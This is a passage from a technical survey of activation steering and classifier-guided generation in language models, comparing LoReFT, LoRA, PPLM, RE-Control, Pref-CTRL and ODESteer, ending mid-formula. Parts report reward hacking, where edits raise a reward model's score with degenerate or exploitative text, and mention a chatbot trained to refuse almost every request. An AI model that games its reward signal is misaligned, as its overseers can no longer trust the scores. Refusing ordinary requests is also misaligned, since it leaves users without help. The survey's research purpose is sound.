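Arithmetic was the exception, with the smaller LLaMA reaching 26.0% with LoReFT and 37.5% with LoRA on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Arithmetic tasks require the model to write out its reasoning before answering, and *ReFT* suggests that the effect of editing the prompt's representations fades as the response gets longer. Length can't be the whole explanation, because LoReFT did well on instruction-following, where the responses were also long. Calculations may be more sensitive than essays to a slight loss of precision.

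The LoRA scores in this comparison came from earlier papers. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) surveyed 64 studies of LoRA-based methods and found that fewer than 30% had tuned the learning rate, so published LoRA scores can be lower than the method's best. Some of the earlier work may also have tuned directly on the test sets, which would have raised its scores, whereas *ReFT* chose its settings on separate development data. LoReFT originally trained for more passes over the data than LoRA, but it kept its lead on commonsense tasks when the number of passes and the batch size were matched, scoring 79.5 and 83.1 on the two LLaMA models. DoRA, a refined form of LoRA, came much closer to LoReFT than LoRA did, scoring 85.2 on Llama 3 8B.

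LoReFT trains few parameters but may still use many examples, such as the roughly 170,000 questions in the commonsense training set. The best evidence for sample efficiency comes from instruction-following, where LoReFT reached a win rate of 81.9% with 1,000 examples, slightly better than LoRA trained on the full dataset, which is about 64 times larger. The paper also describes training a chat model on five examples, in under 30 seconds, to imitate GOODY-2, a chatbot that refuses almost every request. It gives sample answers from this model but no score.

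### Later tests and stability problems

Other groups have had less success with LoReFT. *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (Lai, Fraser and Titov, 2025) compared methods using 200 examples per task, which should suit an edit with few parameters. The tests covered reasoning, language understanding and text generation on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. LoRA beat ReFT on nine of the ten average scores, though several of the gaps on Llama were under one point. On reasoning, ReFT raised Llama's score from 53.7% to 66.0%, nearly as high as LoRA's 66.6%, but lowered Qwen's from 78.7% to 72.7%.

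Each of these scores is an average over five choices of training settings. Averaging lowers the score of a method that works well only with the right settings, and Lai and colleagues report that ReFT was sensitive to the number and choice of layers. A developer who can test many settings may therefore get better results from ReFT.

The weakness in mathematics has persisted with newer models. Liang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias-Restrained Prefix Representation Finetuning for Mathematical Reasoning*, trained five of them on the arithmetic dataset that *ReFT* had used. LoReFT lowered the average scores of all five. Llama 3 8B fell from 74.6 to 68.1, for example, and Qwen3 8B from 92.8 to 85.4. LoRA changed the averages by less than one point either way, so the models had little to learn from the dataset, but only LoReFT made them much worse.

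Liang and colleagues studied a different method, which rescales and shifts activations at every token. They attribute its trouble with mathematics to poor first steps in the reasoning and to a disturbance in how activations represent numbers, which builds up as the model writes. LoReFT, as designed in *ReFT*, does not edit the tokens the model generates, so errors cannot build up in the same way. The cause of LoReFT's trouble with mathematics is still unclear.

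LoReFT may also work poorly on larger models. In the RePS experiments, Wu and colleagues describe it as "failing almost catastrophically" on them. On Gemma 3 27B, LoReFT scored 0.13 with the ordinary loss and 0.44 with RePS, while a single trained vector scored over 1.2 with either. They had not found good settings for LoReFT on this model because the search would have taken an impractical number of runs. LoReFT might still work at this size, but a method that needs so much tuning loses much of its claim to be efficient.

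### Costs of training and use

Unlike CAA, training an edit requires backward passes, which carry the gradient from the output to the edited layer. The computer has to keep intermediate results in memory for this, although it never updates the model's weights. One run can still be short. LoReFT took 18 minutes on one graphics processor for 1,000 examples, and RePS took five to eight minutes per concept. Finding good settings takes more computation, and the RePS study needed about 1,000 runs to do it.

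Training also requires complete example responses, whereas CAA can use a single answer letter. The responses are cheap if another model can write them. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 per AxBench example. For a trait such as honesty, someone also has to check that the responses are honest.

Developers can merge LoRA into the model's weights, and they can turn a constant vector added at every token into a bias term in the layer. They can't merge LoReFT in either way, because it edits only selected prompt tokens, while a weight matrix or bias term acts on every token. The software therefore has to interrupt the model's normal computation to apply the edit each time it processes a prompt.

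In *ReFT*, editing the last prompt token at ten layers with rank 8 added only about 0.05 seconds to the time taken to generate 256 tokens. *On representation steering* puts the extra computation per generated token at essentially zero, and the extra memory at about 0.39% for a rank-8 edit at one layer with a context of 4,096 tokens. LoRA needs the same memory unless it is merged into the weights, and developers often leave it unmerged when one model serves many customers with different adaptations.

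## How classifier guidance works in language models

Classifier guidance follows the gradient of a score during generation, whereas LoReFT's parameters are fixed before anyone uses the model. The reasoning behind classifier guidance comes from Bayes' rule.

### Bayes' rule and its two gradients

Let x be something a model generates, such as an image or a sentence, and let a be an attribute it should have. The model supplies p(x), the probability of x. A classifier supplies p(a | x), the probability that x has the attribute. Bayes' rule combines them:

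p(x | a) = p(x) p(a | x) / p(a).

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

log p(x | a) = log p(x) + log p(a | x) − log p(a).

The last term is the same for every x, so it vanishes from the gradient with respect to x:

∇ log p(x | a) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(a | x).

The language model's gradient points towards outputs that are likely under the model, and the classifier's gradient points towards outputs that the classifier scores highly. Different people can train the two networks on different data. To control a new attribute, a developer only has to train a new classifier.

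Classifier guidance suits image diffusion models well. These models start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until a picture remains. Researchers train a classifier on partly noisy images and add its gradient to each denoising step. The method depends on pixel values being continuous, so that a small change still gives a valid image. Text is harder to guide this way because words are discrete, and no word lies 1% of the way from "good" to "great".

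Li, Thickstun and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation*, got around this by building a diffusion model for text. Diffusion-LM represents a sentence as a row of continuous vectors, one per word. It denoises all of them together and only at the end rounds each vector to a word. To control the result, the system takes three gradient steps after each denoising step to increase

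λ log p(x | previous step) + log p(a | x).

The objective is Bayes' rule with a weight λ on the fluency term. Earlier work on images left this term out, but Li and colleagues found that they needed it to generate fluent text.

The model had 80 million weights and was trained on 50,000 restaurant reviews for the control tests. It scored 86.0 out of 100 on writing sentences with a required grammatical structure, while a fine-tuned GPT-2 scored 76.4. It included a required fact, such as a five-star rating, 81.2% of the time, compared with 89.9% for the fine-tuned model. Adding the gradients of two classifiers controlled facts and grammar at once, scoring 69.8 for facts and 74.8 for grammar. A combination of two fine-tuned models scored 61.7 and 29.2.

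Diffusion-LM can adjust the rest of a sentence to fit a mistake because it revises all the words at once. But it was worse at predicting text than an ordinary transformer and took seven times as long to generate it. Most language models write from left to right, so guidance has to work on something other than a whole draft.

### PPLM, the first version for ordinary language models

*Plug and Play Language Models* had already applied the rule to a left-to-right model, GPT-2 with 345 million weights. Its method, PPLM, edits the model's stored record of the text so far. For every token, attention computes a key, which determines how strongly later tokens draw on that token, and a value, which is the information they receive from it. Models cache these vectors to avoid recomputing them. Editing the cache changes how the text continues without changing the existing words.

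PPLM goes through these steps for each new token:

1. Run the model and compute log p(a | x), the attribute score.
2. Work backwards through the model to find the gradient of the score with respect to the cached keys and values.
3. Move the cache a short way along the gradient, and repeat this between 3 and 10 times.
4. Run the model with the edited cache to get new probabilities for the next token.
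5. Mix these with the original probabilities and sample a token.

Write H for the cache and ΔH for the edit, which starts at zero. Each move in step 3 is

ΔH ← ΔH + αg / ‖g‖^γ, with g = ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH),

where α is the step size and γ controls how far the method evens out the lengths of the steps.

PPLM applies the fluency half of Bayes' rule in two places. The gradient includes a small penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the new token probabilities have moved from the original ones. Step 5 then samples in proportion to p̃ᶜp¹⁻ᶜ, where p̃ is the edited probability, p is the original one, and c is usually between 0.8 and 0.95, so a token that was almost impossible before the edit tends to stay unlikely. PPLM can also generate several passages, discard the repetitive ones and keep the one with the highest attribute score.

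The attribute model can be very small. For topics, it was a list of words, and the score was the logarithm of their total probability, which needs no training. For sentiment, it was a single-layer classifier with about 1,000 parameters per attribute. The classifier was trained on film reviews but still worked on passages about potatoes and paintings.

PPLM's results are now mostly of historical interest, since they concern topic and sentiment in a small model from 2019. Human raters judged 11.1% of unedited passages to be on the requested topic, compared with 46.9% of edited passages and 51.7% when PPLM also chose among several edited passages. For sentiment, choosing among unedited passages worked about as well as editing one (41.5% against 39.6%) and produced much more fluent text (3.65 against 2.79 on a five-point scale). Combining editing with choosing reached 73.7%.

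A toxicity classifier also reduced the share of toxic passages from 63.6% to 4.6% on prompts designed to provoke them. On ordinary prompts that named an ethnic or religious group, toxicity fell for two groups but rose from 8% to 10% for the third. PPLM did badly at precise control. In the Diffusion-LM tests, it included the required fact in only 9.9% of sentences and ran 60 times slower than guided Diffusion-LM.

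### Guidance without activation gradients

Much of PPLM's cost comes from working backwards through the whole language model for every token. FUDGE, a later method, applies Bayes' rule directly to the choice of the next token. It trains a classifier to predict from an unfinished text whether the finished one will have the attribute, and then reweights the candidates:

p(token | text, a) ∝ p(token | text) × p(a | text + token).

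GeDi works similarly but gets its weights from a smaller language model trained for the attribute. Neither method edits activations, so neither needs a gradient during generation.

Reweighting works well when the classifier can predict early how the text will turn out. FUDGE included the required fact in 69.9% of the restaurant sentences, but scored just 17.9 on grammatical structure. Li and colleagues explain that after one early mistake, FUDGE's classifier gives every continuation a low probability, so FUDGE has little basis for choosing among them.

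Classifier-free guidance does without the classifier as well. Rearranging the gradient equation gives

∇ log p(a | x) = ∇ log p(x | a) − ∇ log p(x).

A model that can generate both with and without the attribute therefore already provides the gradient that a classifier would have supplied. In a language model, the system can compute the next token's probabilities once with an instruction in the prompt and once without it, then exaggerate the difference:

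score = log p(token | text) + w[log p(token | text, instruction) − log p(token | text)].

Setting w = 1 gives ordinary prompting, and a larger w strengthens the instruction's effect. The method needs no training, but it roughly doubles the computation for each token.

### The two-dimensional example

In the toy case, the first entry of the activation, h₁, represents flattery. Suppose a classifier estimates the probability of flattery as p = σ(h₁), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The gradient of log p is then (1 − p, 0).

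For A = (3, 2), the classifier's probability p is already about 0.95, so a step of size 2 moves the first entry by only about 0.09, giving roughly (3.09, 2). For B = (0, 2), p is 0.5, so the same step moves the first entry by 1, giving (1, 2). CAA at strength 2 moved both activations by 2.

To reduce flattery, the system would instead follow the gradient of log(1 − p). This would move A by about −1.91 and B by −1, so the activation with more flattery would get the larger correction.

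This adjustment depends on the choice of score. If the score were the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which here equal h₁, the gradient would be (1, 0) everywhere, and both activations would move by 2, as in CAA. PPLM's division by the gradient's length has a similar effect because, with γ = 1, every step has the same length, however confident the classifier is.

A linear classifier can vary the size of the edit but always moves activations along one line. A nonlinear classifier can also vary the direction. If the score were h₁h₂, its gradient would be (h₂, h₁), which is (2, 3) at A and (2, 0) at B. The edit would be more flexible, but at A it would change the topic more than the trait.

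### RE-Control: following a value function

Developers usually care about the quality of the whole response, which is hard to judge halfway through. Reward models, which are trained on human preferences, score finished responses. RE-Control's value function predicts that score from a partial response.

Kong and colleagues first have the model answer a large set of prompts, record its activation at every token and score each finished answer with a reward model. They then train the value function V towards these targets:

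- at the last token, the reward r;
- at any earlier token t, the value function's own estimate one token later, V(hₜ₊₁).

Training thus passes information about the reward backwards from the end of the answer. This is the Bellman equation of control theory. During generation, the edit u starts at zero for each token, and the system repeats

u ← u + α∇V(h + u)

a fixed number of times. The model then chooses the next token from h + u.

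RE-Control's theoretical objective is to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty on the size of the edits, but Kong and colleagues leave out the penalty in practice and keep edits small by limiting the step size and the number of steps. The value function estimates the reward expected if the model continues the response without further edits, so its estimates become less reliable the more the system intervenes.

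In the experiments, RE-Control edited only the last layer. Computing the gradient therefore takes little compute, because it passes through the small value network and not the language model. An edit at the last layer can affect the text only by changing the next token's probabilities. Adding a vector u to the activations changes token k's score by wₖ · u, where wₖ is that token's output vector. RE-Control as tested is therefore closer to FUDGE than to PPLM. Kong and colleagues suggest that it does well because editing activations is more flexible than changing token probabilities, but a test on the last layer can't establish that.

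The comparison used two sets of human preferences: HH-RLHF, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness, and SHP, which contains answers from Reddit. GPT-4 judged how often a model's response was better than the one people had preferred. The prefix scorer in the table reweights tokens by predicted reward, much as FUDGE reweights them by predicted attributes.

| Win rate (%) | Unedited | Fixed vector | Prefix scorer | RE-Control | Prompting | RE-Control and prompting |
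|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, HH-RLHF | 57.6 | 64.3 | 74.6 | 75.6 | 66.0 | 80.3 |
| Falcon 7B, HH-RLHF | 42.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 58.0 | 52.3 | 62.6 |
| Vicuna 7B, SHP | 40.3 | 49.3 | 41.0 | 58.0 | 56.6 | 63.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, SHP | 56.3 | 57.0 | 64.0 | 71.0 | 59.6 | 77.0 |

RE-Control beat the fixed vector by 5 to 14 points. Each HH-RLHF figure comes from 300 prompts, so chance could explain the 5-point gap on Falcon and RE-Control's 1-point lead over the prefix scorer on Vicuna. The fixed vector consisted of the weights of a linear model that predicted the reward from the activation after the prompt, so it was not a CAA vector. The value function learned from activations throughout the response, so RE-Control may owe part of its lead to richer training data.

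On SHP, prompting came within 1.4 points of RE-Control for Vicuna, and for every model, combining the two methods worked better than using either alone.

Kong and colleagues also compared RE-Control with two methods of fine-tuning on preferences, both using LoRA. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) updates the weights by reinforcement learning against a reward model, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse responses. On HH-RLHF with Vicuna, the average reward was 5.894 for the unedited model, 6.048 for DPO, 6.089 for PPO and 6.214 for RE-Control. These results favour RE-Control, but its value function was trained to predict the same reward used to score the methods.

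### Data and running time

*Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* points out that training RE-Control's value function on 349,000 SHP prompts takes storage as well as time. As a rough illustration, storing one 100-token response per prompt, with 4,096 two-byte numbers per token, would take about 286 gigabytes. The reward model scores these responses, so people don't have to label them, but someone must first have trained the reward model on human judgements.

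Generation also takes longer. With 32 prompts in each batch, RE-Control raised the time for the HH-RLHF test from 0.60 to 0.85 hours on Vicuna and from 0.67 to 1.93 hours on Falcon. Kong and colleagues call the difference negligible at this batch size, but the time on Falcon nearly tripled. RE-Control was still much faster than the prefix scorer, which took 32 hours on Vicuna and 48 on Falcon. Kong and colleagues recommend fine-tuning for users who prioritize fast responses, because its extra computation happens during training.

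### Learning from preference pairs

RE-Control scores each response separately, although its datasets consist of pairs. Pref-CTRL keeps the same kind of edit but adds two terms to the value function's training loss. The first is

−log σ(V(h⁺) − V(h⁻)),

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the final activations of the preferred and rejected responses. It pushes the preferred response's value above the other's. The second is

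(V(h) − V(h⁺))²,

where h is the final activation of the model's own response. It keeps the two values close, so that the value function does not come to rate the model's responses far above the ones people chose.

Ashrafi and colleagues tested Pref-CTRL with two models, two datasets and three judge models, and also trained a DPO baseline with LoRA. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the win rates were:

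| Win rate (%) | RE-Control | Pref-CTRL | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, SHP | 53.5 | 53.7 | 56.3 |
| Hermes 3 8B, SHP | 60.9 | 61.4 | 65.8 |
| Vicuna 7B, HH-RLHF | 73.3 | 74.6 | 81.2 |
| Hermes 3 8B, HH-RLHF | 73.1 | 73.6 | 75.8 |

Pref-CTRL beat RE-Control in all twelve comparisons across the three judges, but by a point or less in eight of them. Its lead was about two points on datasets that the value function had not seen. Ashrafi and colleagues conclude that Pref-CTRL matches DPO, but DPO looks better on these figures because it won ten of their twelve comparisons. RE-Control's earlier advantage in average reward did not carry over to win rates.

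On HH-RLHF with Hermes, CAST, the gated form of additive steering, had win rates of 86.0%, 79.9% and 74.7% with the three judges, compared with 85.7%, 84.3% and 73.6% for Pref-CTRL. RE-Control's clear lead over a fixed vector may therefore reflect a weakness of that vector more than of additive steering in general. Even choosing the best of several ordinary responses came within 1.5 percentage points of Pref-CTRL with two of the judges.

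All of these tests used single-turn prompts. The step size and number of steps also need tuning, and good values may differ between domains.

### Optimising the whole response

RE-Control can't revise a token once the model has written it. SEA, from *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025), instead optimises a continuous version of the whole response. It starts from the distribution that reinforcement learning from human feedback would ideally produce:

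p*(response) ∝ p(response) × exp(reward / β),

where β controls how closely the result stays to the original model. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reward in place of the classifier's log-probability. SEA draws from the distribution by Langevin sampling, which repeatedly moves a draft along the gradient and adds some random noise.

SEA needs no value function, so developers don't have to collect and store all the activations. But it has to run the reward model during generation and process the entire response many times. It runs on models such as Llama 3 8B, which are much larger than the GPT-2 models used in early guidance research.

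### Small steps and barriers

Additive steering and guidance are closely related. *ODESteer* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats an edit as movement through activation space, where v(h) gives the direction at each point h. Additive steering, h′ = h + αv(h), is then a single large step along a path that may curve.

They also derive CAA's vector from a classifier. Suppose that activations with and without the behaviour follow normal distributions centred on μ₊ and μ₋, with the same unit spread in every direction. Let the score be the log of the ratio of the two densities, log p₊(h) − log p₋(h). Its gradient is

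−(h − μ₊) + (h − μ₋) = μ₊ − μ₋,

which is the difference of means. CAA therefore follows a classifier's gradient exactly if the activations have this simple shape. If they don't, the best direction may change from place to place.

ODESteer allows for this with a nonlinear score,

s(h) = w · φ(h) + b,

where φ(h) contains polynomial features, such as products of entries, and w and b come from training on examples with and without the behaviour. It takes several small steps along the gradient and recomputes the direction after each one. With the toy score h₁h₂, a single step of size 1 moves B from (0, 2) to (2, 2). Two steps of size 0.5 lead first to (1, 2) and then to (2, 2.5), because the gradient has turned in between. Steering vector fields, another approach from 2026, also let the direction depend on the current activation.

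Zhao and colleagues report that ODESteer improves on earlier steering methods by 5.7% on TruthfulQA, 2.5% on UltraFeedback, which tests helpfulness, and 2.4% on RealToxicityPrompts. ODESteer needs neither a reward model nor a neural value function, so it is much easier to train than RE-Control.

The score in ODESteer is a barrier function, which engineers use to keep robots and other systems within safe limits. The score is positive in the desirable region and negative outside it. If every move increases the score, then by the theorem Zhao and colleagues use, the activation eventually enters the desirable region and stays there. *BarrierSteer* (2026) builds on the same work in control theory and also learns barriers for steering, with a focus on safety.

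### When the score rises but the behaviour does not

The main objection to guidance is that its gradient only shows how to raise the classifier's score. The classifier is trained on ordinary activations, and following its gradient can lead to activations unlike any in its training data. Image classifiers have a well-known weakness of this kind, in which tiny pixel changes can make them give wrong answers with high confidence. *Plug and Play Language Models* warns that unchecked guidance quickly has a similar effect in language models, producing unlikely text that does well only on the classifier's score.

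When Kong and colleagues increased the number of steps in RE-Control, the average reward rose, fell and then rose again, while coherence and diversity dropped almost to zero. Judged by reward alone, some of this degenerate text would have looked like an improvement. The win rate according to GPT-4 also rose at first, then declined as they used more computation for the edits.

Pref-CTRL is a less extreme case. On HH-RLHF with Vicuna, adding only the preference term to the value function's loss improved the average reward from −5.408 to −5.358 but lowered the win rate with all three judges, by 0.9 to 2.9 points. Ashrafi and colleagues suspect reward hacking. Also adding the term that ties the model's responses to the preferred ones brought the win rates back above RE-Control's and improved the reward further.

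Fine-tuning can also produce text that a classifier rates as positive but human readers do not. The PPLM experiments included a GPT-2 model fine-tuned with reinforcement learning to write positive text. A separate sentiment classifier rated 77.8% of its passages as positive, but human raters rated only 13.3% as positive.

The usual defences limit the size of the edit or keep the text likely under the language model. Step limits work if they are chosen well. Kong and colleagues chose theirs on 1,000 validation prompts by the sum of reward, coherence and diversity, which rules out gibberish but would not exclude fluent text that exploits the reward model. Fluency terms also help only partly. PPLM had two, and its sentiment edits still lowered fluency from 3.54 to 2.79.

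Barriers offer a mathematical guarantee about the learned score, but not about the model's behaviour. If training puts the boundary in the wrong place, the method will reliably move activations into the wrong region. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate score can make steering ineffective or even harmful.

A classifier can also be accurate and still give the wrong direction. If the score is w · h, adding αw to h raises the score by α‖w‖², whatever happens to the text. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes directions in the outputs of attention heads that distinguish examples of a concept very well but suppress the concept when added and promote it when subtracted. The effect appeared for several combinations of model and concept, at strengths that did not degrade the text.

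A step limit would not correct this, because even a small step goes the wrong way. The text can also remain fluent, so the developer has to measure the behaviour itself, using a judge that was not used to train the score. CAA's vectors could have the same fault, but its usual procedure tests each layer by the effect on the model's answers, which should expose a vector that shifts behaviour the wrong way on average.

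## What theory says each kind of edit can do

Every method described so far replaces an activation h with h + Δ(h). In CAA, the change Δ(h) is the same for every h. In LoReFT, it is an affine function of h (a matrix times h, plus a constant vector). In guidance with a nonlinear classifier, it can be a more complicated function of h.

### Constant, affine and nonlinear edits

A constant edit adds the same vector to every activation, so it can't change the difference between any two of them at the edited layer. In the two-dimensional example, no constant vector can remove the flattery from A = (3, 2) and leave B = (0, 2) unchanged.

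Constant edits also fail for some concepts that lie on a circle. Suppose a model represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle, and a developer wants to turn each day into the next. The shift from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the shift from Thursday to Friday. All seven shifts add up to zero, so averaging them, as CAA does, would give no edit.

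An affine edit,

Δ(h) = Mh + c,

can do both jobs. Subtracting the trait entry from itself takes A to (0, 2) and leaves B where it is, and rotating the circle by a seventh of a turn moves every day to the next. Setting M to zero leaves a constant edit, so affine edits include all constant ones. In LoReFT, M = Rᵀ(W − R) and c = Rᵀb, which confines the change to the r learned directions. Rotating the days of the week would need r to be at least 2.

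An affine edit can't switch on at a threshold, because it always changes the midpoint of two activations by the average of its changes to each. The edit that moves A to (0, 2) and leaves B alone would also move (−3, 2) to (0, 2), making a blunt model less blunt. CAST's gate avoids this problem. So does the removal step in RePS, which leaves activations that point away from the trait unchanged.

Classifier guidance can produce all three kinds of edit, depending on the score. One gradient step on a linear score gives a constant edit, and one step on a quadratic score gives an affine edit. The toy score h₁h₂, with gradient (h₂, h₁), is quadratic. A neural network's score usually gives a nonlinear edit.

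Guidance still can't reproduce every affine edit in one gradient step. With a smooth score, if a larger topic entry increases the push on the trait, a larger trait entry must increase the push on the topic at the same rate. The earlier LoReFT example breaks this rule because it set the trait to half the topic entry plus 1 and never changed the topic.

*Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, by Adila and Cooper, includes an "oracle" edit with no fixed form. At each layer, it adds the exact difference between a fine-tuned model's activation and the original model's. The oracle isn't practical because it requires the fine-tuned model, but it shows what an edit would have to do. Its changes lay close to a low-dimensional subspace. Yet when Adila and Cooper replaced them with their best linear approximation, the outputs were about as far from the fine-tuned model's as ReFT's were, or further. This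 can happen because changes that point in only a few directions can still depend nonlinearly on h.

### A weight change as an activation shift

For a single weight matrix, the link between fine-tuning and steering is exact. Since (W + ΔW)h = Wh + ΔWh, changing the weights by ΔW has the same effect as adding ΔWh to the output. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, use this to write several methods as one formula:

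output = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb),

where b is the layer's bias, a constant it adds to every output, and m₁ and m₂ are strengths. Fine-tuning can change both W and b, LoRA changes only W, and a steering vector changes only b.

The link becomes approximate once an edit has to pass through a nonlinear part of the model. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* works through the case of the gated MLP, which most current models use:

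MLP(h) = W_d m, with m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h).

Here φ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If fine-tuning changes the three matrices slightly, the output changes by a sum of three terms, one per matrix, plus much smaller terms that grow with the square of the change. The equivalence is called first-order because it ignores these smaller terms.

Suppose one shifts the MLP's input by Δh instead. The shift can reproduce the terms for W_g and W_u if

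W_g Δh ≈ ΔW_g h and W_u Δh ≈ ΔW_u h.

The same Δh has to satisfy both conditions for every token. Δh generally can't reproduce the third term, ΔW_d m, because its effect still passes through the old W_d. An edit to the MLP's output has no such restriction and could in principle match any change to the MLP's weights.

The MLP's output is only part of what a block passes on. In a small Llama model, it made up 40–70% of the size of the block's total output, depending on the layer. The rest comes from the residual stream, including what attention has added. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* therefore recommends post-block steering, which means editing the block's output after adding these together.

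The drawback is that a linear edit can't always separate the two parts once the block has summed them. The paper proves that the resulting loss is small if inputs with similar MLP outputs also have similar block outputs.

### Why steering and fine-tuning are not interchangeable

A post-block edit and a weight change express different functions. A block can be written as x + WF(x), where F(x) is the features the MLP computes. Changing W affects only the second term, while a linear post-block edit multiplies the whole sum and so changes both terms.

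In this example, a block takes a single number x as input, with F(x) = max(0, x) and W = 1, and the desired output is 2x. In the table, a is the new value of W and b is the factor by which the edit multiplies the sum.

| | Output at x = −1 | Output at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original block | −1 | 2 |
| New weight | −1 | 1 + a |
| Post-block edit | −b | 2b |
| Both | −b | b(1 + a) |
| Desired output | −2 | 2 |

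A new weight alone can't change the output at −1, and the edit alone can't change the ratio between the two outputs. Using both, with a = 0 and b = 2, gives the desired result.

The proof applies to a single block with F fixed. Real fine-tuning can also change F and spread its changes over many layers, so the limits on a whole network are looser. The result is still a reason to try training weights and activation edits together.

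### How well the predictions held up

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* compared rank-8 post-block edits with full fine-tuning on six tasks covering common sense, mathematics and long sequences. The edits trained about 0.04% of the parameters, and LoRA trained about ten times as many. The table gives the average gap to full fine-tuning, in points.

| | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
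| LoRA | −2.2 | −1.7 | +0.8 |
| ReFT, all layers | −6.5 | −10.9 | −4.7 |
| Post-block edit | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Post-block edit, constant vectors | −2.6 | −4.7 | −3.4 |

The post-block edits came close to full fine-tuning in every case. The paper also says they consistently beat LoRA, but LoRA was better on Qwen.

Constant vectors did 2.4 to 4 points worse than rank-8 edits, so letting the edit depend on the activation seems to help. However, rank-8 edits also have more parameters, which could explain part of the difference. Rank-1 edits, which depend on the activation but have nearly as few parameters as a constant vector, did 3.2 points better than constant vectors on Gemma and 0.2 points worse on the small Llama.

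The large gap to ReFT is harder to interpret. Adila and Cooper describe ReFT as editing the MLP's output, which would support their argument about where to edit. But the later paper says that trial and error had already led ReFT to edit the residual stream. If both methods edit the same place, ReFT's constraints or training could explain the gap. The paper acknowledges that its experiments don't fully separate where to edit from how to edit.

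The results extended to other kinds of training. Reinforcement learning on school word problems raised a 1.5-billion-weight model's score from 10.2% to 84.3% with a linear post-block edit and to 81.5% with LoRA. The starting score is very low for a model already trained to reason, so much of the gain probably came from learning to present answers in the expected form. On an instruction-following test, win rates were 11.0% for the linear edit, 10.5% for LoRA and 11.5% for full fine-tuning. The standard errors were about half a point, so these differences are too small to rank the three methods.

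Training weights and edits together helped less than the theory might suggest. The two tend to learn the same directions early in training, so the paper's method forces the edit's output to be perpendicular to LoRA's. The paper reports gains of up to 3.8 points over either method alone. That figure matches the small Llama's result on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where joint training scored 88.5 and rank-8 LoRA scored 84.7. But rank-16 LoRA, which has slightly more parameters than the joint method, scored 88.4. Across nine combinations of model and task, joint training beat rank-16 LoRA five times, by at most 0.6 points, and lost three times, once by 5 points.

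### Turning a LoRA into a steering vector

The equivalence can also run from weights to vectors. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, start from a trained LoRA and multiply its weight change by a strength s. For small s, the activation at a given layer is approximately

h(s) ≈ h(0) + s · dh/ds,

with the derivative taken at s = 0. They average the derivative over many prompts to get a fixed steering vector. The error in the approximation is at most ½Ks², where K bounds the second derivative, so doubling the strength quadruples the bound. Averaging over prompts adds a further error, which is small if the derivative hardly varies between them.

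Kunda and colleagues tested their vectors on three styles, alone and in combination: elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language. A classifier checked the results. Their best vectors produced the requested style 46.4% of the time on average across three models, compared with 27.4% for CAA. Most of this lead came from Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The best competing method was within about 3 points on Mistral 7B and about 1 point on Gemma 4 E2B.

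RE-Control and ODESteer can make more flexible, nonlinear edits than CAA, but they scored lower here, at 12.9% and 23.2%. Whatever edits they could make in theory, their training didn't produce ones that worked well for these styles.

Combining the LoRAs directly in the weights produced the requested style 79.9% of the time, 33 points more often than the vectors did. This gap shows how much a single constant vector can leave out, but it isn't a clean measure of the approximation error, because the LoRAs acted at every layer and the vectors at only one.

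### Nearly linear layers

These approximations would be of little use if a layer responded very differently to different inputs. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) tested this using Jacobians. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix that predicts how a small change in its input will change its output. If a layer's Jacobians are similar for different inputs, the same small edit to those inputs will change the layer's output in similar ways.

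In Gemma 2 2B, the dominant directions of 50 Jacobians per layer, computed from unrelated prompts, had a similarity of about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 in early and late layers, but less in the middle ones. Even for prompts about the same concept, the similarity in the middle layers was only around 0.5. Additive steering usually works best in those layers for broad behaviours, yet the effect of a vector added there may depend more on the input than it would elsewhere.

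The linear prediction also gets worse as the edit gets larger. For a shift of length ‖δ‖, each layer's error is at most

½L‖δ‖²,

where L measures how strongly the layer curves. Later layers then carry this error forward and add their own. A small edit at one layer is therefore relatively easy to predict. Large edits, or edits at many layers, can end up far from where a first-order calculation puts them.

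Skifstad and colleagues respond by measuring the trait again at each layer and correcting what remains. Their edit is

Δ(h) = (β − v · h)Kv,

where v is the trait direction, β is the target level and K is a matrix computed from the Jacobians. This is an affine edit, and its size depends on how far the activation is from the target. On Llama 3 8B, it reduced toxic continuations from 5.14% to 0.12%, compared with 0.56% for Activation Addition. A simpler controller with the same targets but no Jacobians reached 0.66%, so predicting how an edit spreads through the layers seems to have helped.

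### What happens at large strengths

Xu and colleagues measured what happens as the strength increases, for weight changes, LoRA and steering vectors alike. For each question, they took one answer that showed a concept and a matching one that did not. They defined preference as

log P(answer with the concept) − log P(answer without it).

A second measure, utility, tracks the total probability of the two answers. It falls if, for instance, the model starts to produce nonsense.

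All three kinds of edit gave similar curves on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. Preference rose linearly with edit strength, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* interprets steering in Bayesian terms, as a change in the model's prior belief in a concept. Under Bayes' rule, a change in the prior odds adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, which would fit the linear part of the curve but not the levelling off.

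To explain the bend, Xu and colleagues assume that ordinary activations lie near a curved surface, or manifold, and that later layers handle activations badly once they are far from it. For strength m, they model preference as

(αm + β)D(m) + c,

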